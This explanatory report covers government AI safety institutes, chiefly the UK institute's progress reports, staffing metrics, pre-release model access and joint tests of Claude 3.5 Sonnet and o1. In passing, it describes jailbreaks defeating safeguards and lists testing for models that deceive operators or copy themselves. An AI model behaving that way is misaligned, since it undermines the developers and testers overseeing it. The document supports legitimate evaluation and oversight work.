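# Progress reports and first-year reviews of government AI safety institutes

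## What are AI safety institutes, and what have they published about their own work?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), researches their risks and shares its findings with ministers, companies and similar bodies abroad. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023. Countries including the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. A year after the British launch, Ilott and Leung counted ten such bodies in *Our First Year*, which were about to meet for the first time as an international network.

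The UK institute has also published four progress reports and two yearly reviews of its own work. They are the fullest account any of these bodies has given of its own achievements, and people who ran the organisation wrote all of them.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The founding statement of the UK's AI Safety Institute is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik.

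DSIT argued that developers could build powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to make them safe. It said the developers themselves ran most of the tests on the most advanced systems, without a common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. DSIT also held that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these rely on secret information. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep that knowledge secret.

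The government was poorly equipped for this work at first. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that when Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience.

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute: third progress report*. A government can do little with this agreement unless it has people to run the tests, which probably helps explain why the number of institutes grew over the following year.

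### The three original tasks

DSIT gave the UK institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive foundational research on AI safety, and to help governments, companies, universities and the public share information. It used "AI safety" broadly to mean understanding, preventing and mitigating deliberate or accidental harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The same paper used "AI security" more narrowly to mean protecting AI systems from attackers.

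DSIT defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. Evaluators often give a model a batch of tasks and count how many it completes. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

Counting right answers is only one method. Ilott and Leung describe automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading, and red-teaming, in which experts on a particular threat probe the model through longer scenarios. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials. Novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and the researchers measure whether the model gave them a boost. DSIT wanted evaluations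 to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the security of the systems themselves
- loss of human control, for instance through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a developer releases a model, when the developer can still change it before anyone uses it. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests the institute ran on one frontier model before its release, and another set it ran in April 2024 on models that were already public.

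Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. The most familiar is training the model to refuse when a user asks for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A "jailbreak" is a way of wording or framing the request that gets the model to answer anyway, and testers of safeguards spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks. Safeguards are separate from capability, so a model that is capable of giving dangerous help may still reliably refuse to.

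DSIT gave the institute a research function partly because it did not expect evaluations to be enough. It warned that they might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work. Possible projects included ways to adapt models using sensitive data without leaking it, better methods for cases where testers underestimate a system, and approaches to safer design that companies were neglecting.

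Information exchange was the least technical of the three tasks. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can share, and DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary for those who volunteered to take part. The institute also took on the secretariat for an international review of the science of AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

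### Regulators, company teams and non-profit evaluators

The UK institute lacks a regulator's usual powers to order, forbid or fine. DSIT stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests and that it bears no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Ilott and Leung added that the institute never endorses a model as safe.

Three years after its launch, the British institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relied on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for tighter control of AI on 30 November 2026, he asked companies to work with the institute and offered them its expertise for independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The American body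 also lacked a statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

A company's own safety team works on the model and can press for changes during development, but the company has a financial interest in the launch. DSIT wanted external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

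Non-profit evaluators are harder to tell apart from an institute, because both are outside the AI companies. One of them, ARC Evals, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce existed in its final form, testing whether unreleased systems could copy themselves and adapt. The Taskforce took it on as a partner. The government added money (an initial £100 million) and a connection to the national security services. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Government involvement also brought public accountability, because DSIT ministers answer to Parliament for the work.

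That arrangement has drawbacks, since the institute is independent of the companies but is part of a government department, and its first chair reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It also cannot publish all its results, because some contain sensitive material. The public therefore hears about tests whose results it cannot fully verify, which is similar to the situation DSIT complained of in 2023.

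### Names and predecessors

Several of these bodies have changed their names, some more than once, and older documents carry the older names.

| Body | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 (announced) |
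| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | between late July and 12 October 2026 |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 (first meeting) |
| Network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

The OECD dates the latest British name change to January 2025, but the institute's own notice gives 14 February. The newest American name can be dated only to between 21 July 2026, when Bennet (2026) still used the old one in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and 12 October, when the new one appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Canada's institute is also abbreviated CAISI.

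### The UK institute's reports on itself

The British record consists of six short documents. The first, *Frontier AI Taskforce: first progress report* (Hogarth, 2023), announced an advisory board, new recruits and partner organisations. *Frontier AI Taskforce: second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) followed less than eight weeks later. The most recent, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements.

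| Document | Date | Author | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First progress report | 7 September 2023 | Hogarth, chair | 2,000 words |
| Second progress report | 30 October 2023 | Hogarth, chair | 1,600 words |
| Third progress report | 5 February 2024 | Hogarth, chair | 1,600 words |
| Fourth progress report | 20 May 2024 | Hogarth, chair | 2,000 words |
| *Our First Year* | November 2024 | Ilott and Leung, director and chief technology officer | 1,600 words |
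| *Our 2025 year in review* | 22 December 2025 | Beaumont, director | 1,100 words |

Hogarth began the first report by calling the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". In the second, he explained why he was writing again so soon: "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Each report resembles a founder's letter to investors, written by the person in charge and listing hires, partnerships and launches. The accounts, which an investor would also expect, appeared in DSIT's annual report instead.

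Hogarth seems to write mainly for machine-learning researchers who might take a job at the institute. Five of the six documents invite applications, while Beaumont's closes by thanking partners in government, industry and academia. The Treasury was presumably another audience, since DSIT had promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade only if the institute could demonstrate a continued need for the money. Recruitment and funding gave the reports' authors reasons to dwell on success, though that doesn't make the reports false. The government's website nonetheless labels the first three "independent report".

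Other institutes have mostly published test results, guidance, benchmarks and write-ups of joint exercises instead of such reviews. One of these exercises was a US and UK test of an Anthropic model, which *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted among the first real signs of collaboration. By November 2026 the American body had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

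The UK institute still writes for the public, but not always about its own work. On 29 November 2026, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day he read MPs passages from it about the pace of AI development and the risk of losing control of AI, according to a transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

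### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and counterfactual impact

The six documents mix claims that need quite different evidence, and it helps to sort them before checking any.

An input is what an institute spends or hires. In the third report, Hogarth named "the cumulative years of frontier AI experience in our team" as the institute's main performance measure and announced that it had grown from 150 to 168. Payroll records and CVs would show whether that is true, but the figure would have risen even if the new staff had never tested a model.

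An output is something the institute produces, such as an evaluation. Ilott and Leung write, "In our first year, we've conducted evaluations on 16 models". They do not say how many of the 16 the institute saw before release or how deeply it tested each one, and readers cannot tell from the count alone whether anybody acted on the results.

An outcome is a change in the world that results from the work. Beaumont claims one in the heading "We uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities", where the fixes are an outcome and the discoveries are an output. The figures under the heading, including 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the company Grey Swan, are counts of discoveries, and no figure is given for fixes. To confirm the outcome, one would want a statement from the developer, or preferably its documents, showing that it changed something because of what the institute found.

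Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institute. The Frontier AI Taskforce came close to claiming it in its first progress report, arguing that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". But the report also describes a third party, ARC Evals, that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. The fair comparison is therefore with a world in which ARC Evals and similar groups carried on without a government institute, perhaps with less access and money, or perhaps with more. Nobody can observe that world, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as a weakness that government testers found in a model after the developer and its other outside testers had missed it.

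## What did the UK institute say it achieved in its first year?

The UK institute changed how it measured success between September 2023 and November 2024. The early progress reports focused mainly on the experience of the people it had hired. In May 2024 Hogarth shifted the focus to what he called products, and in November the main figure in the first-year review was the number of AI models tested. Some of this change makes sense, because a new body has to hire people before it can test anything. But no measure appears in all five documents, so it is hard to tell from them how fast the institute was progressing.

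### Hiring as the first measure

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023, is mostly about people. Hogarth announced a seven-member advisory board, a research director (Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford) and a civil service director (Oliver Ilott, who came from the prime minister's private office). The first outside partners were Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm that would study how frontier AI affects cyber risk, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose two founders would join on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects.

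The main figure was the team's combined experience. DSIT had started with one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the team had over 50 years between them. "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", Hogarth wrote, the Taskforce had raised it by an order of magnitude. That is correct, since 50 is almost 17 times three, but the baseline covers only one department and leaves out any AI expertise in the rest of the government. Hogarth planned to expand the team by "another order of magnitude".

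Seven weeks later, at the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report gave the total as 150 years, which Hogarth described as a tripling of the research team's capacity. He also wrote that the first report had promised to "hold ourselves accountable" by tracking total years of experience. The first report, from September, made only a tentative suggestion, in the sentence beginning with "if".

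The Taskforce also announced in its second report that it had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI for social harms. It had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer it would be able to use for safety research. Its researchers were preparing ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the Bletchley summit. Hogarth expected these to be the most compelling presentations of frontier AI risks by any government, but nobody outside the Taskforce had seen them yet. He credited "our research team and partners" with hundreds of papers at top conferences. The Taskforce was 18 weeks old, so its staff and partners must have written nearly all of those papers elsewhere.

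The experience total had reached 168 years by January 2024. In the third report, from February, Hogarth called it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). This was also the first report to describe testing as under way. The pre-deployment tests focused on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Hogarth gave no results and didn't say how many models had been tested. He quoted praise for the institute from Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Brad Smith and Yann LeCun, all of whom then worked for companies whose models it might test.

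### The arithmetic of summed experience

A team's total years of experience can change in ways that have little to do with how much work the team can do. Suppose a team has a professor with 20 years of experience and an engineer with two, for a total of 22. If the professor leaves, the institute has to hire ten more engineers with two years each to get back to 22. The eleven engineers could probably run many more tests than the original pair, yet the total would be the same. An institute that wanted to raise its total quickly would hire the most senior people it could find, whether or not it needed them.

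The total years of experience also rise when nobody joins. A team of 23 researchers who stay in their jobs gains 23 years of experience every year, or almost six each quarter. When someone leaves, hiring a person with similar experience restores the total, even if the person who left was the only one who understood a particular test.

Hogarth did not define "frontier AI experience" or say how he counted part-time staff. For example, Gal kept his post at Oxford when he became research director, and it is unclear whether the total includes all his years of experience.

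A rough average suggests that the definition was broad. A minister told Parliament that the department had 14 researchers in the Taskforce, in a written answer that appears to date from October 2023 and is republished on the website Parallel Parliament. Dividing 150 years of experience by 14 people gives almost 11 years each, which is a lot for a field as young as frontier AI. Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth introduced in the third report as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had eight years in machine learning altogether. Either the team grew considerably in the last days of October, or the 150 years included academic work in older kinds of machine learning or people whom the minister had left out.

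The February figures, 168 years of experience across 23 technical researchers, give a lower average of about 7.3 years each. The institute had nine more researchers than in October but only 18 more years of experience, or two years per extra person. The new recruits may have been more junior, departures may have removed some years, or the two totals may have covered different groups of people. The reports give no breakdown, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. A deliberate move towards younger engineers might have been good for the institute, whereas losing experienced leaders would probably have been bad for it.

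The sum also counts only past experience and doesn't show how long people will stay. *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), a DSIT job advert, offered a fixed-term contract of 18 to 24 months. An engineer with ten years of experience would have added ten years to the total on arrival, even though the contract lasted two years at most.

The fourth report, in May 2024, gives no total for its researchers' experience and does not explain why. Growth in the total had already slowed, from a tripling in seven weeks to a rise of 12 per cent over roughly the next three months, but the total was probably still rising. The institute had over 30 technical researchers by May, and at February's average they would have had about 220 years of experience between them. Hogarth may have left the total out simply because the institute now had better things to report.

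### How many researchers did it have?

Headcount is a more useful measure than summed experience, because it gives at least a rough idea of how many tests a team can run. The institute's publications are inconsistent about what the February figure means. Hogarth wrote that "we have onboarded 23 technical researchers" and that the institute aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, the summary on its website, says the institute had brought in 23 "new" researchers since October.

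The word "new" on the website is probably a mistake. If 23 people had joined the 14 already there, the institute would have had about 37 researchers in February, unless several had left, and Hogarth would hardly have described the team in May as "over 30". If 23 was the size of the whole team, it grew from 14 to 23 to just over 30, which is plausible. Also, 23 newcomers would surely have had more than 18 years of experience between them.

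| Date | Summed experience | Technical researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | not given |
| September 2023 | over 50 years | not given | 6 named |
| October 2023 | 150 years | 14 (minister's answer) | 11 |
| February 2024 | 168 years | 23 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 | not given |
| November 2024 | not given | not given | not given |

It is unknown whether the institute reached 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024. Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their November review, and no official figure for December 2024 appears to exist. The *Performance report* (2025) in DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2025 covers the institute's change of name and a new team working on criminal misuse, but does not include the number of people who worked there.

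The institute could have reached the lower end of its target by hiring slightly faster than before, but it could also have fallen a few people short. It added at least eight researchers in the three and a half months between February and May, a little over two a month. To grow from just over 30 in May to 50 in December, it needed to add between two and three a month, and to reach 60 it needed about four.

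The next official figure came much later, when DSIT wrote in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. "Technical staff" may be a wider category than "technical researchers", so the two series are not strictly comparable. The institute clearly passed 60 at some point, but it is unclear when. The figure can also be compared with Hogarth's September 2023 plan to expand the team by another order of magnitude, which would mean about 140 people if measured from the 14 researchers of October 2023.

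The partner numbers are harder to interpret because a "partner" could be a company building tests for the institute, a non-profit whose founders had come on secondment, or a research group that the Taskforce was "engaging" with. The count of 11 in October 2023 matches the names listed, and Hogarth wrote in February that the network had doubled to over 20. He did not say what the partners were paid or what each had delivered. The fourth report and the first-year review give no total for partners.

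### Departures among the research leaders

The third report announced Irving and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as research directors. It also announced two departures, including that of David Krueger, a Cambridge machine-learning academic. Hogarth wrote that Krueger was "returning to his work in academia and advocacy around AI safety" after helping to set up the organisation. This fits the original arrangement, since the first report had described his job as helping to plan the research programme in the run-up to the summit, which was now over.

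Hogarth's explanation of Chowdhury's departure is less clear. He wrote that the institute had agreed with her to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives", and that this was "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". He did not give any other reason. Her arrival had been one of the main announcements of the second report, 14 weeks earlier. Neither she nor Krueger seems to have publicly explained why they left, so there is no good basis for guessing at a dispute. Two of the first four senior researchers Hogarth had presented to the public had left within five months of the first report, though the experience total still rose.

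Rajkumar, whose three years were the starting point for the measure, left the civil service in August 2024. In a post quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), he called his two years there "an honour and a privilege". Ilott and Leung did not mention his departure in their review three months later.

Arrival dates were also less clear than they seemed. Hogarth announced in February 2024 that Irving was joining. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024, and spent the months between on family travel and his own mathematical project. If the January total of 168 years already included his eight, they made up almost half of the increase since November.

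In a post on the AI Security Institute's website, Irving also recalled asking before he joined what he would do there if evaluations were already covered. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He later started a team working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hiring an experienced person before deciding what he would work on seems to have worked well in this case. It also shows why total years of staff experience are weak evidence of progress, since a new hire's years count in full before anybody knows what the hire will work on.

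### Three products

The AI Security Institute's fourth report was published on 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. In a section headed "First, we built state capacity…", Hogarth listed seven things the institute had built or done in its first year, ranging from the research team and the agreements reached at Bletchley to plans for a San Francisco office and a new website. In another, headed "…and now we ship", he presented three products.

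The first product was government safety testing. The institute's April tests of public models had covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards, and it now published the main results. Hogarth wrote that the models could provide some knowledge that can be used for good or harm, that they struggled in other areas, and that even basic jailbreaks could get past their safeguards. This was the first progress report to include any of the test findings.

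The second product was Inspect, a software library for running evaluations that the institute released for anyone to use. The third was the interim version of the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. Counting the report as the institute's product slightly overstates the institute's role, since it provided only the secretariat.

Still, this was a change from the earlier reports, which gave a total of 168 years of staff experience that outsiders could not assess. Outsiders could now read the test results and the scientific report, and they could download Inspect and judge it for themselves. All three are outputs, and Hogarth did not claim that a company had changed a model because of them.

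He also reported that the institute's AI agents (systems that carry out strings of actions) placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. This result is relevant to safety testing because evaluators who cannot get a model to perform at its best may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

### Sixteen models and three lines of work

Ilott and Leung organised their November review around three lines of work. The first was to become the leading authority on assessing the safety of models. They reported that the institute had spent thousands of hours building sets of tests, could run several testing exercises at once, and had evaluated 16 models. The review does not name the models or explain whether versions of the same model were counted separately. At least three were frontier models that the institute tested before their public launch,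 according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

The institute's second line of work was developing global standards with other governments and companies. Here the institute listed the international scientific report, joint tests with the US institute and promises that 16 AI companies had made at the Seoul summit.

The institute's third line of work was to encourage safety research by others. It had invited outside researchers to collaborate, offered a bounty for new evaluations and begun to fund work on systemic risks from AI. On the day of the review, it also released dozens of its evaluations for use with Inspect.

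These lines differ somewhat from the functions that DSIT had given the institute a year earlier. Evaluation is on both lists. DSIT had asked for foundational research, while Ilott and Leung emphasised getting other people to do research. DSIT's third function, information exchange, had largely become a programme of international standards and agreements. The change may well have been sensible, as Ilott and Leung wrote that "there was no playbook" for such an institute. But they did not say how far the institute had got with each of its original functions.

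The number of models tested, 16, is the figure in the five documents most closely tied to the institute's purpose. But the institute could raise that number by testing more models less thoroughly.

### What the reports leave out

None of the five documents gives the institute's cost, so a reader cannot judge from them whether 16 evaluations or three products were good value. However, a minister confirmed the £100 million in start-up funding to Parliament three weeks after the first report, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to TIME, this was around ten times the US institute's budget.

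The staffing figures also cover only part of the organisation. In February 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers, it and the government's AI policy directorate together employed roughly 200 officials, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The answer does not give separate figures for the two bodies. Hogarth often thanked the civil servants who handled recruitment, policy and negotiations, but he did not say how many the institute employed.

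The reports mention almost no failures. In the fourth report, Hogarth left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" that the institute had overcome, and he named none of them. The reports give no example of a test that went wrong or a project that the institute abandoned. They also don't mention companies refusing access. TIME reported that in 2023 the government asked the leading companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and dropped the request when the companies objected. In the second report, Hogarth wrote only that the Taskforce was working with the companies to get access.

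Research Professional News reported that, eight days after the fourth report, a House of Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models. Hogarth had written of "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing such models. Both statements could be true if some companies cooperated and others did not, but a reader of the progress report alone would not have known about the dispute.

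In fairness, the documents were short public updates, intended partly to recruit. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest challenge he had faced, because companies could pay far more. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* treated that report largely as a call for applicants. Researchers want to work with accomplished colleagues, so a large experience total could help attract recruits even though it was a poor measure of what the team could do. Spending would normally be reported in DSIT's annual accounts.

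This reply justifies the missing costs better than the missing targets, because an update meant to attract applicants does not need a budget table. But Hogarth chose to call one number a key performance indicator and to set a hiring target with a deadline. The institute then stopped reporting the number and never publicly mentioned the target again. Two more sentences in the November review would have settled both, and they probably would not have put off applicants.

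## Did companies let the institutes test models before release?

Companies let the UK institute test some models before release, and from mid-2024 there is good evidence of this for several named models. But the institute does not appear to have published a total for these pre-release tests, and its main counts combine them with tests of models already on sale. Companies gave access voluntarily, and in autumn 2026 the White House asked two of them to hold back new models.

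### What the companies agreed to

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web reported in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what they had pledged to share. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce was describing the pledge as "deep model access", to which the three companies had "already committed". Early access is not necessarily deep access, since a tester can receive a model weeks before its launch and still only be able to type questions into it, as a customer would.

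The Bletchley summit in November produced the agreement that the institute has cited ever since. The published text is weaker than Hogarth's later summary, which said that nine companies had agreed to testing before and after release. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. The statement lists ten companies, or nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. None of them promises in it to give the UK institute a model, and it sets no minimum testing period or penalty for refusing.

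The governments also accepted a role in making sure outsiders test models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies on the list are American, so this wording gave the US government the leading role for their models. The British claim rested mainly on another sentence, which preserved each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country.

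Sunak presented the outcome as a plan for the new institute to test models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Four days later, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) returned to the more cautious wording of the summit text. The companies may have promised more in private, but neither they nor the government seems to have published any such promise.

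### The dispute of spring 2024

Different interpretations of what was agreed at Bletchley soon caused trouble. In February 2024, people close to the companies pointed out in the Financial Times that the institute's tests did not legally oblige anyone to change or delay a product. They also wanted the institute to work faster, according to China Daily's account of the story. A government spokesperson replied that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers".

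On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had been able to see leading developers' models before release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan answered that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment, but she would not name any because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

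The same month, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had shared its models with the institute before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the report, added that Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

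The AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, from May, is consistent with this account, since it mentions only one pre-release test, of an unnamed model, and a single company may have cooperated. Hogarth's phrase "real engagement" suggested more, but he may have been including talks about future access. In February he had written of pre-deployment testing on "models", in the plural.

Later in May, Clark's committee, which qualified its concern about access with the words "if true", asked the government to settle the matter. According to Computer Weekly, it wanted to know which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found and whether developers had made changes as a result. It also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, said such refusals contravened the summit agreement. That seems too strong, because the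 published text committed nobody to much, but ministers had encouraged people to read the agreement that way.

Ministers were still declining to name models almost two years later. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the kind of early access Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on its access to models, according to Parallel Parliament.

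Access improved soon after the dispute. Anthropic let the UK institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch, and by that autumn OpenAI was sharing an unreleased model too. Politico's report therefore seems to describe a slow start more than a lasting refusal, at least by those two companies. No similar evidence has emerged for Meta.

### Sixteen models, then more than thirty

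The institute's headline figures do not settle how much of its testing came before release.

| Date | Claim | Number tested before release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Three companies have committed to "deep model access" | none claimed |
| February 2024 | Pre-deployment testing has begun | not given |
| May 2024 | Tests on one frontier model before release, and on other models already public | one, unnamed |
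| November 2024 | 16 models evaluated | not given |
| December 2025 | More than 30 models tested | not given |

Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with the UK AI Safety Institute to test their most advanced models. The institute also regularly tested public models, and the total of 16 that they gave includes both kinds. TIME counted at least three models that the institute had tested before launch, and the institute's April 2024 exercise covered four public ones. The other nine could have been tested before or after release. In *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), officials said they wanted to work with more companies.

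The figure for December 2025 has the same problem. Beaumont gave the total as "more than 30". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, including some open-source ones. The institute did not exist in 2022, so it must have tested any models from that year after their release.

Beaumont's heading, "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", is also difficult to confirm. Both totals are cumulative, so the heading is true of the running total, but testing even one more model would have made it true. If the true figure was 31, the institute had added 15 models in the 13 months since its first-year review, slightly fewer than in its first year. If it was 35, the institute had added 19, more than in its first year.

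The better evidence comes from individual models. Besides the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the AI Security Institute lists alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon describes non-public access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. At least two leading American companies therefore shared models repeatedly. The proportion of important releases that the institute saw in advance is unclear, because nobody has published a list of the models it asked for and did not get.

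### How much time and how deep the access

Companies control access to their unreleased models, but UK AISI chooses which ones to try to test. In an early account of its approach, the institute said that it could not test every model, so it picked those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and how widely available the models would be.

Later in 2024 the institute described how long its tests took. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three levels of effort:

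- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report.
- Standard testing adds manual work, such as new attacks on safeguards and some probing by experts, and takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing can include full expert red-teaming and studies with human volunteers, and takes several weeks.

A worrying result at one level of testing triggers the next. The institute called this plan an ideal that it was still working towards. If a company provides a model ten days before launch, the first tests may take up all of that time and show that several more weeks are needed. To save time, the institute designed its tests and drafted the form of its reports before a model arrived. It was also considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company planned to release.

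The depth of testers' access matters as much as how long they have it. The institute asked for a "helpful-only" version of each model, one the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. When an ordinary version refuses, a tester cannot easily tell whether it could have answered. The institute also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and talk to the company's own testers.

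At least one company later largely met these requests. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and let it read the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. Such access depends on what each developer agrees to, so the depth of one test is a poor guide to the depth of others.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

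The fullest public record of early access comes from two tests that the UK and US institutes ran together in late 2024. The tests covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the institutes' report that they tested Claude.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both say only that the institutes had "a limited period" of access, without giving the number of days. The institutes shared their findings with each developer before the model's release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after release and the o1 results 13 days after.

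Both exercises covered biology, hacking skills, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with others already on the market. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model wrote a command, and the software ran it on a virtual computer and sent back the result. These last two steps repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the US hacking test of o1, for example, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It got credit for a puzzle if any attempt worked.

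| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

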